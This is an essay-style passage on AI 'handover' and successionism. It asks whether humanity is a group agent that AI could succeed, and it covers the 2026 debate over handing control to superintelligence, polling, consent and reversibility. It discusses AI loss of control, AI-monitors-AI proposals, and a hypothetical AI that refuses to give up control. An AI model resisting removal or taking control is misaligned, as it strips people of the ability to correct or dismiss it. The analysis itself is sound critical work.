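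The philosopher Margaret Gilbert describes a closer tie in *Joint Commitment* (2015). People commit themselves jointly when each openly shows willingness and everyone knows that the others have done so, as when Bob asks Lily to dance and she says yes. Someone who decides by herself to have lunch at a café can change her mind by herself, but normally neither Bob nor Lily can cancel the dance alone, and each is entitled to complain if the other walks off. People can also commit themselves to believing or valuing something "as a body", which means behaving together as a single believer or valuer would. In one of Gilbert's examples, Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician. When he announces that he is about to prove an important theorem, Betty must not look amazed, whatever she privately thinks.

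Suppose everyone in a village privately loves the old oak on the green. Someone who proposed cutting it down would upset the others but would not betray them. If the villagers had resolved at a meeting to treasure the oak, they could rightly rebuke anyone who tried to cut it down, even if most of them had since grown tired of it.

Gilbert does not think that a joint commitment creates a new centre of consciousness. De Vecchi (2015), in *The Plural Subject Approach to Social Ontology and the Sharing Values Issue*, objects that this account treats valuing solidarity as just another belief that people can commit to, like the belief that it will rain. She prefers the view of the German philosopher Max Scheler, who thought that people grasp values by feeling them. Machines could share a society's values by talking and acting in the right ways if Gilbert is right, but if De Vecchi is right, machines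 without feelings could only act as if they shared them.

Humanity has probably never jointly committed to anything, since eight billion people have not all told each other that they are willing. Gilbert allows shortcuts. If Jane tells her husband to decide where they go, his choice commits them both. Governments might similarly commit their citizens when they sign a declaration of human rights. But many people never gave their government that authority, and some live under governments they would remove if they could.

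A group can also hold a value as an aim of its own. Such a group, called a group agent, is organised so that it has its own beliefs and aims, decides what to do about those aims, and acts on its decisions. An oil company, for example, pursues profit every day, even if most of its employees don't care whether it makes a larger profit this year and haven't agreed with each other to care.

### When a group must overrule its members

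Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group agency* (2011) that companies, churches and states really are agents. Pettit sets modest requirements for agency in *Five elements of group agency* (2023). A robot that sets fallen bottles and glasses upright counts as an agent because it registers where each object lies and adjusts its movements to suit. But he denies that strangers on a beach become a group agent when they form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but nothing about how they are organised determines what they would do if they found a life raft, or if the child were on a crumbling cliff. *Collective Wisdom* draws the same contrast between a central bank's monetary policy committee and a random crowd of pedestrians.

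Organisation matters because a group can contradict itself even when none of its members does. Suppose a committee of three has to decide whether AIs should replace humans. All three agree that AIs should do so if and only if AIs are conscious and conscious AIs would have better lives than people.

| Member | Are AIs conscious? | Would conscious AIs have better lives? | Should AIs replace humans? |
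|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sofia | Yes | No | No |
| Tom | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A group's majority can accept each of two premises but reject the conclusion that follows from them. This can easily happen in large groups too. If 60 per cent of an electorate accepts each premise, and people's opinions on the two are unrelated, only 36 per cent accept both.

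The committee can restore consistency only by approving replacement, denying that AIs are conscious, or denying that they would have better lives. Unless somebody changes their mind, each option commits the committee to a view that two of its three members reject. Pettit calls this choice between following the members and being consistent the discursive dilemma. He and List proved in 2002 that it can arise under almost any procedure that settles each question only by members' views on that question. Their theorem resembles Arrow's, but it concerns judgements instead of rankings.

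Pettit's simplest remedy is a straw vote. The members vote on one question at a time and check each result against the earlier ones. When they find a contradiction, they discuss which result to give up, and if nobody will compromise, the group may have to dissolve. They need this discussion because if they always kept the earlier results, the order of voting would determine the outcome. Ravi, Sofia and Tom would have to approve replacement if they voted on the premises first, but if they voted first on consciousness and then on replacement, they would have to reject replacement and conclude that AIs would not have better lives.

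A sceptic can object that the members' own beliefs and choices still fully explain what the group does. Suppose Sofia sees where the vote is heading and says, without believing it, that AIs are not conscious. The committee then rejects replacement on the ground that AIs have no experiences, which only Tom believes. To explain this, we need to know Sofia's tactics, and studying the committee's "mind" doesn't help. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* similarly argues, after an empirical test, that the dilemma is a lesson in how to design institutions and does not show that group minds exist.

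A committee's aims can help us predict what it will do if its procedures are stable, just as we can predict the moves of Dennett's chess computer by treating it as if it wanted to win. For succession, whether a group has a mind in some deeper sense matters less than whether its procedures give it definite aims that a successor could take over.

Pettit adds that people in a group agent must go along with it knowingly, unlike ants, which he thinks act more or less mechanically. They may do so reluctantly, like a worker who takes a job only because she would otherwise starve. He also requires a group agent to be able to give its word. When a board announces that its company intends to open a factory in Spain, the announcement itself makes this the company's intention. The board therefore cannot later claim to have been mistaken about what the company intended, whereas a person who says she wants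 to move to Spain may later find that she misjudged her own feelings.

### A company, a state and humanity

These requirements suggest three questions to ask about any group that supposedly has aims.

| | How does it form aims? | Who corrects contradictions? | How does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Shareholders and directors vote | Managers, directors and courts | Employees follow instructions |
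| State | Voters, parliaments or rulers decide | Ministers, parliaments and courts | Officials, police and soldiers carry out decisions |
| Humanity | Governments sign treaties on particular subjects | Nobody has general authority | States, firms and individuals mostly act separately |

A company easily counts as a single agent. If one department promises to cut emissions while another plans a coal mine, the board can make them choose. A state usually counts too, though its ministries may work against each other for years, and in a civil war there may be no single agent left. Dictatorships are a doubtful case. Pettit remarks that when everyone follows one person's orders, the real agent may just be the dictator, acting through other people.

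Even when a state is an agent, the society it governs may not be. Belgium went 541 days without a fully empowered government after its 2010 election, while Belgians continued to work, marry and debate politics. A state's aims can also differ from its society's values, as when a parliament passes a law that most citizens dislike.

Humanity fails, or nearly fails, on all three questions. The United Nations General Assembly can pass resolutions, but most are not binding, and the International Court of Justice can judge only disputes between states that have accepted its authority. Governments can promise to limit global warming while subsidising petrol, and no institution is responsible for making humanity choose between the two. This supports Sutton's premise that no organisation gives humanity a unified point of view.

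### Humanity as an adolescent

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks we should nevertheless look at the world from humanity's point of view. In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, he notes that a typical species lasts about a million years and that humans have existed for about 200,000, a fifth of that time. On the scale of an 80-year life, humanity would be about 16. Ord thinks the comparison fits because humanity, like a teenager, is quickly growing stronger and more able to get into trouble, and often takes short-term benefits without considering the long-term harm.

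Ord admits that "humanity is not a coherent agent", since people disagree deeply and compete constantly. He replies that this is true of every collective agent, and that we still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. But a company has a board that can settle disputes, and humanity, divided into rival states, has no equivalent. The difference may be one of degree, but it could still be large enough to make humanity more like a classroom of teenagers than one teenager with conflicting impulses.

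*Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (Sandberg, 2025) quotes a passage from *The Precipice* in which Ord goes further and treats humanity as a group agent made up of "all of us over all time". That is even harder to defend on Pettit's account, because the dead can no longer go along with anything and future people cannot do so yet. Ord also offers a more modest reading, on which we talk about humanity's character simply to find weaknesses in how people behave together. This does not require humanity to be an agent, just as a doctor can say that a city has an unhealthy diet and mean only that its residents eat badly.

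Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, defends the stronger view that civilisation itself could have virtues. One is patience, which would lead a civilisation to start projects whose benefits come only after everyone who began them has died. It could do this through institutions, even if most of its members were impatient. Similarly, science can correct mistakes that individual scientists are too biased to see. This helps make sense of Knutzen's idea that science is a project of humanity, although scientists in many institutions can pursue the same project without forming a single agent.

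Sandberg answers two objections about history. The first is that humanity cannot choose anything, because its behaviour follows general laws whatever individuals decide, just as the pressure of a gas doesn't depend on the path of any one molecule. He replies that small events can change the course of history. In 1944, for example, the Bretton Woods conference created the International Monetary Fund and made the dollar the world's reserve currency, and chance events there affected the result. The second, opposite objection is that history is so chaotic that humanity has no stable character. He replies that institutions make behaviour more regular, as the Catholic Church did in medieval Europe.

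These replies show that large-scale collective action is possible, but in both examples the agents were particular institutions. Sandberg accepts much of this. He calls humanity's present capacity for autonomy "questionable", because reflection in its institutions has too little control over what states do. He sees a beginning in agreements such as the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He thinks that AI might help people coordinate, and that humanity might then one day reflect and act together well enough to count as autonomous. In that case, an AI that people used to reach their own decisions would have helped create the agent that successionists assume already exists.

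### Can humanity lose control?

Warnings about AI often treat humanity as an agent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, for example, applies its definition of control to individuals, organised groups and humanity as a whole. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. Unlike most definitions, this one puts goals first. A farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after a good harvest, because control over the fields does not by itself get him what he wants.

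To be in control, an individual or group must meet four conditions. It must be able to set goals and change them later. It must have a working loop of observing the world, deciding what to do and doing it. It must have enough power and flexibility to deal with obstacles. If it relies on other people or systems, their goals must fit its own well enough. A group whose members cannot "come together" to choose goals fails the first condition.

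By this standard, humanity has little control to lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that some critics similarly argue that people never had control. But towns, families and countries do set goals and often achieve them. AI could take that ability away without gaining any control itself, for example by disrupting the food supply. Nearly everything people fear when they talk of humanity losing control could happen to these smaller groups. Humanity as a whole mainly stands to lose the chance to become able to set goals, which would disappear if AI displaced people before they had built the institutions to do it.

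### Orders without a purpose

The economist Friedrich Hayek would have objected to that ambition as well. In *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought* (1968), he uses two Greek words to distinguish kinds of order. A taxis is an arrangement somebody makes for a purpose, such as a household, a firm or a government. A cosmos forms without a plan because its members follow certain rules. A market is a cosmos, and so is society as a whole. People can use a cosmos for many purposes, some of them conflicting, but Hayek says that "a cosmos has no purpose" of its own.

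He blames the contrary belief partly on language. We call both a household and a country's trade an "economy", though only a household has a budget and a list of priorities. He also thinks our ideas still suit small groups in which everyone knows the common goal. A hunting party can aim at one deer, but a million people in a city can live in peace only if they don't all have to aim at the same thing.

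Hayek accepts that a society can have values. He distinguishes will, which aims at a particular result and ends when people achieve it, from opinion, which is a lasting attitude to kinds of conduct. He thinks members of a large free society can share the opinion that stealing is wrong, but not a will directed at concrete ends. The political philosopher John Rawls, who disagreed with Hayek about much else, later wrote in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that a democratic society has no final aims of the kind that people and associations have. For example, a church may exist to save souls, but a country with many churches and many atheists cannot have that purpose.

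If Hayek is right, humanity has shared rules that AI could inherit, but no shared purpose. A civilisation of machines that kept promises and did not steal would be continuing something people share, but if it filled the galaxy with computers "for humanity", it would be following the plan of particular people.

Hayek probably goes too far in saying that large societies can never share concrete ends. Countries on both sides of the Cold War worked together to eradicate smallpox, and hardly anyone wanted the disease to survive. But they did this through the World Health Organization, a deliberately created organisation (a taxis, in Hayek's terms) with members, a budget and a staff. Governments gave the campaign its purpose, and it ended once smallpox was eradicated. People can create many such purposes without society having a single scale that ranks them all.

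A superintelligence might weaken another of Hayek's arguments. Hayek says that an organiser can use only what he knows, whereas an unplanned order can use everything its members know. An AI that knew vastly more than any official might plan an economy well. But it would still have to get the plan's goals from somewhere, because it could not learn what society is for from better knowledge of prices.

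### Whose gain makes up for whose loss?

People who think of society as one large person are also likely to misjudge sacrifices. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls accused utilitarians of taking a principle that makes sense for one person and applying it to a whole society. Someone may reasonably accept pain at the dentist's today to avoid worse toothache next month, because she benefits later. If a government hurts her so that a stranger avoids toothache, she gets nothing in return. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there is "no social entity with a good" that could make up for her loss, only different people with their own lives.

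The separateness of persons is a strong objection to the claim that humanity would gain by giving way to happier minds. The people who lost their homes or their freedom would not be the minds who became happy, and there would be no larger being that gained overall. The objection is weaker against a utilitarian who doesn't claim that humanity would gain. She can say that she adds up welfare because every individual counts, and that she does not imagine society as a person. The separateness of persons also gives no reason to oppose a succession in which nobody loses anything, although other arguments might.

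A group agent can have aims without having welfare. A company may aim to sell more shoes than any rival and fail. The failure may harm its workers and shareholders, but few people think the company itself suffers. Similarly, Pettit's robot can aim to set bottles upright and not mind when it knocks one over.

### Could a country be conscious?

Nozick's view would need qualifying if some groups had experiences of their own. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists should take this possibility seriously. Materialists think we are conscious because of how the matter in our brains is organised. Most of them accept that rabbits are conscious, and that intelligent aliens with very different bodies could be.

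He imagines creatures that look like woolly mammoths but whose heads and humps contain ten million tiny insects instead of neurons. The creatures talk, form couples and enjoy Shakespeare, though no single insect understands language. He also imagines squid-like aliens whose limbs can detach and travel across the sea while still thinking together through light signals. Anyone who accepts that both are conscious cannot deny that the United States is conscious on the grounds that its parts are animals or that there are gaps between them.

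The United States also handles a lot of information. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion connections. Schwitzgebel gets the same figure for the country by multiplying 300 million Americans by the 100 million or so light-sensitive cells in an eye, and counting one three-hundredth of their stimulation as information from other people. He accepts that the number alone proves little about consciousness, since a huge download is presumably not conscious. But the country also uses information to pursue goals and monitor itself. It counts its population, looks out for dangerous asteroids and sends its army around mountains.

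David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that a country may differ from a brain because its intelligence comes mostly from its citizens' own intelligence and only slightly from how they interact. The country would then be like a mammoth run by two little people talking in its hump, which nobody would say has a mind of its own. Schwitzgebel answers that 300 million people exchange far more information than two, and that parts of an ordinary brain also do much of their work separately before sharing the results.

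*How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015) proposes another way to avoid that conclusion. Schwitzgebel objects in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle it relies on may not exclude every real group. The principle also makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members, and he thinks it looks designed to give the desired answer. He is unsure, however, whether his own argument shows that the United States is conscious, or only that materialists need a better theory, or that nobody should trust grand theories of the mind.

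Schwitzgebel's argument gives successionists very little help. He compares the United States with rabbits and hamsters, and says humanity as a whole may not act as a unit enough to be a comparable case. Even if the United States had feelings, nobody would know whether it enjoyed achieving its aims. Sandberg finds it hard to imagine a civilisation suffering while all its members were doing well. An American who became convinced that her country was conscious would have, in addition to 300 million people, one more being to care about, perhaps with the inner life of a rabbit.

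### What a successor could continue

An institution can keep its aims through a complete change of staff. Suppose the trustees of a charity that exists to eradicate malaria gradually appoint AI systems to run the clinics, keep the accounts and finally sit on the board. If the new board follows the charter, corrects its own contradictions and keeps the promises that earlier boards made, the charity has kept its aim, although that does not make the change a good one.

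A democracy is harder to continue in this way, because its aims depend on its voters. An AI could carry out the last elected government's programme for a thousand years, as an executor carries out a will. But if AI replaced the citizens, their procedure for changing that programme would be gone, even if the constitution's text stayed the same.

Joint commitments would end with the people who made them unless machines had already joined in those commitments. If AIs bought every house in the village, they would own the green without having promised anyone to treasure the oak. If most people value something without a joint commitment to it, an AI could value it too. But people value many conflicting things, so the AI or its makers would have to choose which to keep.

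Humanity currently has no aim of its own for AI to inherit. Musk's "success condition" therefore doesn't describe a goal of humanity's, though it may well describe one of Musk's. That could change if people built institutions through which humanity could form aims and act on them. A successor might then have aims to inherit, but humanity could also use those institutions to refuse to be succeeded.

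## Handing control to AI by choice, and who could consent

Institutions strong enough to refuse a successor on humanity's behalf could also accept one. Governments might agree to put AI in charge permanently while people lived on in comfort. This succession by choice would differ from replacement because nobody would have to die or go childless, and from gradual disempowerment because somebody would have decided on it.

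Handing control to AI could later lead to humans being replaced. An AI with complete control might decide that there should be fewer humans, or none, and people would have given up the means to stop it. The danger depends on how much control people hand over and whether they can get it back. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights can take back control next week. A parliament that lets AI write the budget can still vote it down, but after thirty years of approving the AI's budgets, its members may no longer know how to write one themselves.

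### Government as a service

Scott Alexander, who wrote about Moloch in 2014, defended handover in *Against Against Handover*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in October 2026. He describes several designs, and Teslo thinks he favours the fifth, which he calls "God". People would build a godlike AI, become convinced it was fully aligned, and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The AI would choose a direction for both itself and humanity. Teslo points to *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, as a more concrete plan.

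Alexander argues that government is a service, which AI could automate like any other. On this view, people want safe streets, clean water and fair courts, but few want to run a sewage works. If AI supplied all this better than ministers and officials do, insisting on human ministers would be like insisting on human lift operators. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026), describes others who reason the same way from self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Likewise, once AI is clearly better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, they think refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

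The comparison with cars works when everyone has the same goal. All passengers want to arrive alive, but a government also has to choose between goals that people disagree about. It decides, for example, how much to spend on pensions rather than schools, and whether doctors may help patients die. People's preferences don't generally combine into one ranking, so even a perfectly informed AI would have to make some of these choices for them. Most services also have competitors, so someone who dislikes a bakery can go to another one, but nobody could switch away from an AI "God" that governed everyone.

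AI may not even improve the service. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, argues that if government agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may give them better-looking justifications rather than better decisions. This is a serious problem for governments that add AI to existing agencies, which is probably how a handover would begin. It is less serious for a superintelligence that had abolished the agencies and had no budget of its own to defend. However, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), deny that artificial general intelligence promises a truly post-human bureaucracy.

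### Living under a good ruler

Teslo objects to handing control to AI even if it goes well. She warns people who want humanity to survive that the futures they consider good may preserve much less of human life than they imagine. People would live comfortably but no longer decide where their civilisation was going. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also sees no good account of how people would stay useful to one another once machines did all the work. She doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

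A defender of handover could reply that most people already have almost no say over the direction of civilisation, because one vote hardly ever decides an election. But voters in a democracy can remove a government together, and they often do, whereas under "God" people could not do so even if they all agreed.

The writer Jack Despain Zhou goes further in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026) and denies that there is any single human will for an AI to carry out. He sees every person, group and AI as a coalition of wills struggling for control. He thinks this struggle is often productive and that no diplomacy can end it with everyone winning, so a permanent peace would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. Yudkowsky once hoped a superintelligence could find humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, but Zhou thinks even one person doesn't have one. With his daughter about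 to be born, he writes "I do not consent" to put his answer on record.

In one of his smaller examples, a friend asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of Pokémon Blue, a game the friend had never run, and had a world record after a couple of days. The friend chose this freely and got what he wanted. But a record is usually worth having partly because the holder had to learn how to set it. Self-government may likewise be valuable partly because citizens work out their laws themselves, even if they argue for years and end up with a mediocre law when they could have been given an excellent one.

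It is not always bad for some people to lose permanently, though. People who want to bring back slavery have lost, hopefully for good, and they have no just complaint. An AI that prevented slavery and mass murder but left everything else to people would avoid much of Zhou's objection. He would presumably ask why anyone should trust it to stop there, since he thinks no single force deserves authority over everybody.

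### Is there any other plan?

In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) dislikes handover but thinks that building superintelligence probably leads to it. The only plan he knows of that avoids handover without being at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI. The other proposals seem to him either worse or too unstable to last. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover but have no better solution. In his view, they talk about doing something democratic and hope that someone, perhaps with help from wiser AIs, will find a solution.

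One proposal Mowshowitz examines comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who thinks people should keep control. Barak would use AI to monitor AI, and would keep aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones never became strong enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz admires Barak's post but notes that the plan needs a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon says it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals, because those that bet on it have done best.

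Mowshowitz's own alternative has a similar weakness, since rivals would have to agree not to build superintelligence and then check that nobody was cheating. If they could do that, they might also be able to agree on Barak's speed limit, though a complete ban would leave less to argue about. If they can do neither, it hardly matters whether a handover is desirable, because nobody can choose. A smaller step would be to find out how much of their own work AI companies have automated. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants governments to get reports on this.

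### The dispute of November 2026

Mills, citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, reported on 25 November 2026 that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI rather than fight to keep it. Mills also described an old Anthropic slide, which came out during a lawsuit, about a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it got full corporate approval. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company's head, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

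Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at the rival company Meta, had already written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, another rival, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Altman's colleague Dean Ball says there is a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles that a handover will happen, though he told Axios that only some of the people who expect it think the outcome would be good. Mowshowitz notes that the AI alignment researcher Jan Leike has disavowed any such consensus.

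Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that he said AI should be subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), he added that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. He distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thinks more automation is often desirable.

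He also accuses his rivals, in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He would consider limits on AI that develops more powerful AI by itself. His own company has already moved some way towards such AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that by September Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's codebase. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's position is that it would not be safe to let Claude build the next leading model without substantial human oversight and understanding.

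The Straits Times also notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, several of which Mills had listed. He has said that people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that AI systems may one day lead research teams and give humans orders. These remarks fit his distinction between tasks and government fairly well, and he has said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. The distinction fits less well with an economy he imagined in a 2024 essay, in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. He offered this only as one possibility, but deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

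Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts Amodei's denial that he supports handing control to AI. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer that support from Amodei's writing, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, doubts the denial because of what the company does, arguing that trying to replace people with machines, which nobody voted for, is incompatible with a truly democratic approach to AI. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. Lovely and Mowshowitz could both be right, since someone can sincerely oppose government by AI while building the systems that make it likely.

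Nobody has good figures on how common support for handover is. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it, and that support is higher inside the AI companies, but no survey of the community backs this up.

### What the public wants

*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) has better figures for the American public. It presents a poll in which Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success.

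| View | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| See an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Only 20 per cent of respondents welcomed a world without work. Teslo stresses that they were judging futures in which nothing goes wrong. Anthropic's head of alignment puts the chance of extinction above 10 per cent, so by that estimate people are running a serious risk for a future most of them don't welcome.

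The poll covers one country with about 4 per cent of the world's people, and hardly any respondents can have thought about superintelligence for long. The wording also seems to matter, since more people would stop AI from advancing than would rule out superintelligent agents altogether. Even so, these answers would be very hard to read as permission for a handover.

Some of the people building AI know the public is against them. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, said in an interview that nearly everyone will become permanently unemployable. He agreed that people should be angry at him for this, but said he lives in a bubble and won't meet them.

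### Why the idea spreads among people who build AI

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, tried to explain why successionism appeals to people in AI. Kulveit argued that an idea can spread because it relieves an uncomfortable tension, whether or not it is true. Many people who work on AI believe that it could be disastrous, yet they want to see themselves as good. Many also fear extinction, feel sad that machines may make human achievements obsolete, and don't want to be on the losing side of history. And they have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with their dread.

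Successionism relieves all these tensions, because an engineer who accepts it believes that the future will be good and that he is helping to bring it about. Nobody has to design the ideology, because people recombine existing ideas, such as contempt for human cruelty, the charge of speciesism and the comparison of AIs with children, and repeat the combinations that comfort them most. Chatbots can pass these on too. Kulveit thinks that chatbot characters that claim to be conscious, or that make users feel protective, are good at getting people to help them spread.

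A commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected sharply that Kulveit should have answered his opponents' arguments before explaining their motives, and said that one could write a very similar post about belief in AI safety. As an example of what such a post might say, another reader wondered whether being nearly certain of doom is comfortable, because further bad news then hardly hurts and failing to save the world is not really one's own fault. Kulveit replied that he has some of the same worries about such beliefs and has notes for a post about them.

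The objection is fair, since a comforting belief may still be correct, although Kulveit said at the start that he would not ask whether successionism is true, and he listed some counterarguments in an appendix. His account is useful mainly as a reason for builders to check their own reasoning, and it would be more persuasive with evidence. He expects the tension to be strongest among people closest to the work. If Teslo is right that support for handover is higher inside the companies, that is consistent with Kulveit's account, but it could also be because people who already welcomed powerful AI were more likely to apply for jobs there. Surveying people before they join and again some years later would help separate the two explanations.

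Some people don't fit Kulveit's account at all. Lin did not try to present himself as a hero. One commenter who defended AI succession did not work in AI, and argued that humans will probably destroy themselves anyway, in which case it is better if some kind of intelligence survives. Kulveit also says almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he describes, but Shiller defended a closely related view in 2017, before today's chatbots existed.

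### Who could say yes for everyone?

Suppose public opinion changed, and a world referendum approved "God" by 60 per cent to 40. Majorities already impose taxes and speed limits on minorities. The losers have a reason to accept this, because they can campaign and perhaps win the next vote. This referendum would abolish the next vote, so the majority would be using temporary power to make a permanent decision.

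A state can make many decisions for its own citizens, but it has no authority over anyone else's. If the United States and China agreed to hand control of the world to AI, Brazilians would be like a colony whose future two empires had settled by treaty. A company has even less authority. It can make commitments on behalf of its shareholders and set terms for its customers, but an AI company might be able to carry out a handover without permission from anyone affected. Humanity as a whole is not organised as a group agent that could agree to a handover.

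Unanimous consent would avoid these problems, but Zhou has already refused. Letting any one person block a decision would also stop nearly everything governments do. Someone who favours handover might add that hardly anyone has consented to their current government. David Hume made this point in 1748, arguing that a poor peasant no more consents to his government by staying in the country than a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. If governments can be legitimate without consent, perhaps an AI could be too.

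The best reply is that a government's legitimacy depends less on how it began than on whether people can correct it and remove it. Many respectable democracies began with a war or a coup. "God" would fail this test no matter how many people voted for it, but an AI administration that voters could dismiss every four years might pass.

Future people raise the same problem, because they can't vote yet. The world's median age is about 31. If it stayed there, people born after the referendum would make up half of humanity within about 31 years. Thomas Jefferson did a similar calculation in 1789 and concluded that every law should expire after 19 years, since no generation has the right to bind the next. No country follows his rule. Constitutions and dams outlast the people who make them, but later generations can amend a constitution or knock down a dam.

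Kulveit holds that people alive today have no right to make extinction-level decisions for everyone who might come later. He accepts that a future humanity might choose some kind of handover, once people had become much wiser both individually and together. A commenter thought this conceded too much, because one can say of anything that future people might want it. That is a good reason not to prepare for a handover now on their behalf, but it doesn't justify taking the decision away from them.

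Consent also has to be free. The resigned man from the AI laboratory in Teslo's essay accepts a handover for lack of a better option. That alone does not make consent invalid. Doctors rightly accept the consent of a patient with gangrene who agrees to an amputation because she would otherwise die. But the surgeon did not cause the gangrene, and if AI companies create the danger and then offer a handover as the way to survive it, agreeing looks more like handing over a wallet under threat from a mugger.

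Finally, people have to understand what they are agreeing to, and a superintelligence could be very good at persuading them. Kulveit notes that some characters played by ChatGPT 4o have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, though hardly anyone would want that model to run the future. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* gives an older example of persuasion. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle because a prophecy promised that the dead would rise and bring new herds. Tens of thousands starved, and a vote would not have prevented this because most would have voted to kill the cattle.

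### Keeping a way back

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people cannot validly sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. Many other irreversible choices are valid. A kidney donor, for example, still makes all her later decisions herself. People can also validly give up control for a limited time, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast until their ship had passed the Sirens. A permanent handover to AI is closer to Mill's case, even if the AI is kind, because it covers every later decision and never ends.

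A handover that people could reverse would be much easier to justify. Suppose a future under a benevolent AI is worth 1, continued human rule is worth 0.7 and a harmful AI is worth 0, and that there is a 60 per cent chance that the AI is benevolent. A permanent handover is then worth 0.6, which is less than human rule. But if people had a 50 per cent chance of noticing a harmful AI and restoring human rule, the value of the handover would be:

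0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.74

The handover now looks better than human rule, but only if the chance of recovery stays above about 36 per cent. That chance would probably fall every year as people got out of practice. The calculation also leaves out any damage the AI did before people removed it.

Britain's departure from the European Union shows that a legal right to leave is not enough. The EU's treaties let members withdraw, and in 2016 British voters chose to. But the EU had negotiated Britain's trade deals for more than forty years, so Britain had very few experienced trade negotiators and hired a New Zealander as its chief trade adviser. If every country handed control to AI, none would have experienced people left for the others to hire.

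Some people would therefore have to keep running real courts, budgets and towns, because skills such as handling a budget crisis take practice. They would also need information that did not come from the AI, or they might never find out that something had gone wrong. And they would need enough control over power stations, data centres and armed forces to enforce a decision to dismiss the AI.

These precautions would have serious drawbacks. If a human council runs its schools worse than AI would, the children in those schools get a worse education for the sake of protecting everyone else. Countries that kept people in practice might also fall behind countries that didn't, so they would probably need an agreement with their rivals. Each added precaution would also reduce the efficiency gains that made a handover attractive.

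It would be easier to build an AI that gave up control when people asked it to. Anthropic already trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and if similar training worked on a superintelligence, people would not need to be able to overpower it. But people would be most likely to want to remove an AI whose training had failed, and that AI might also refuse to give up control.
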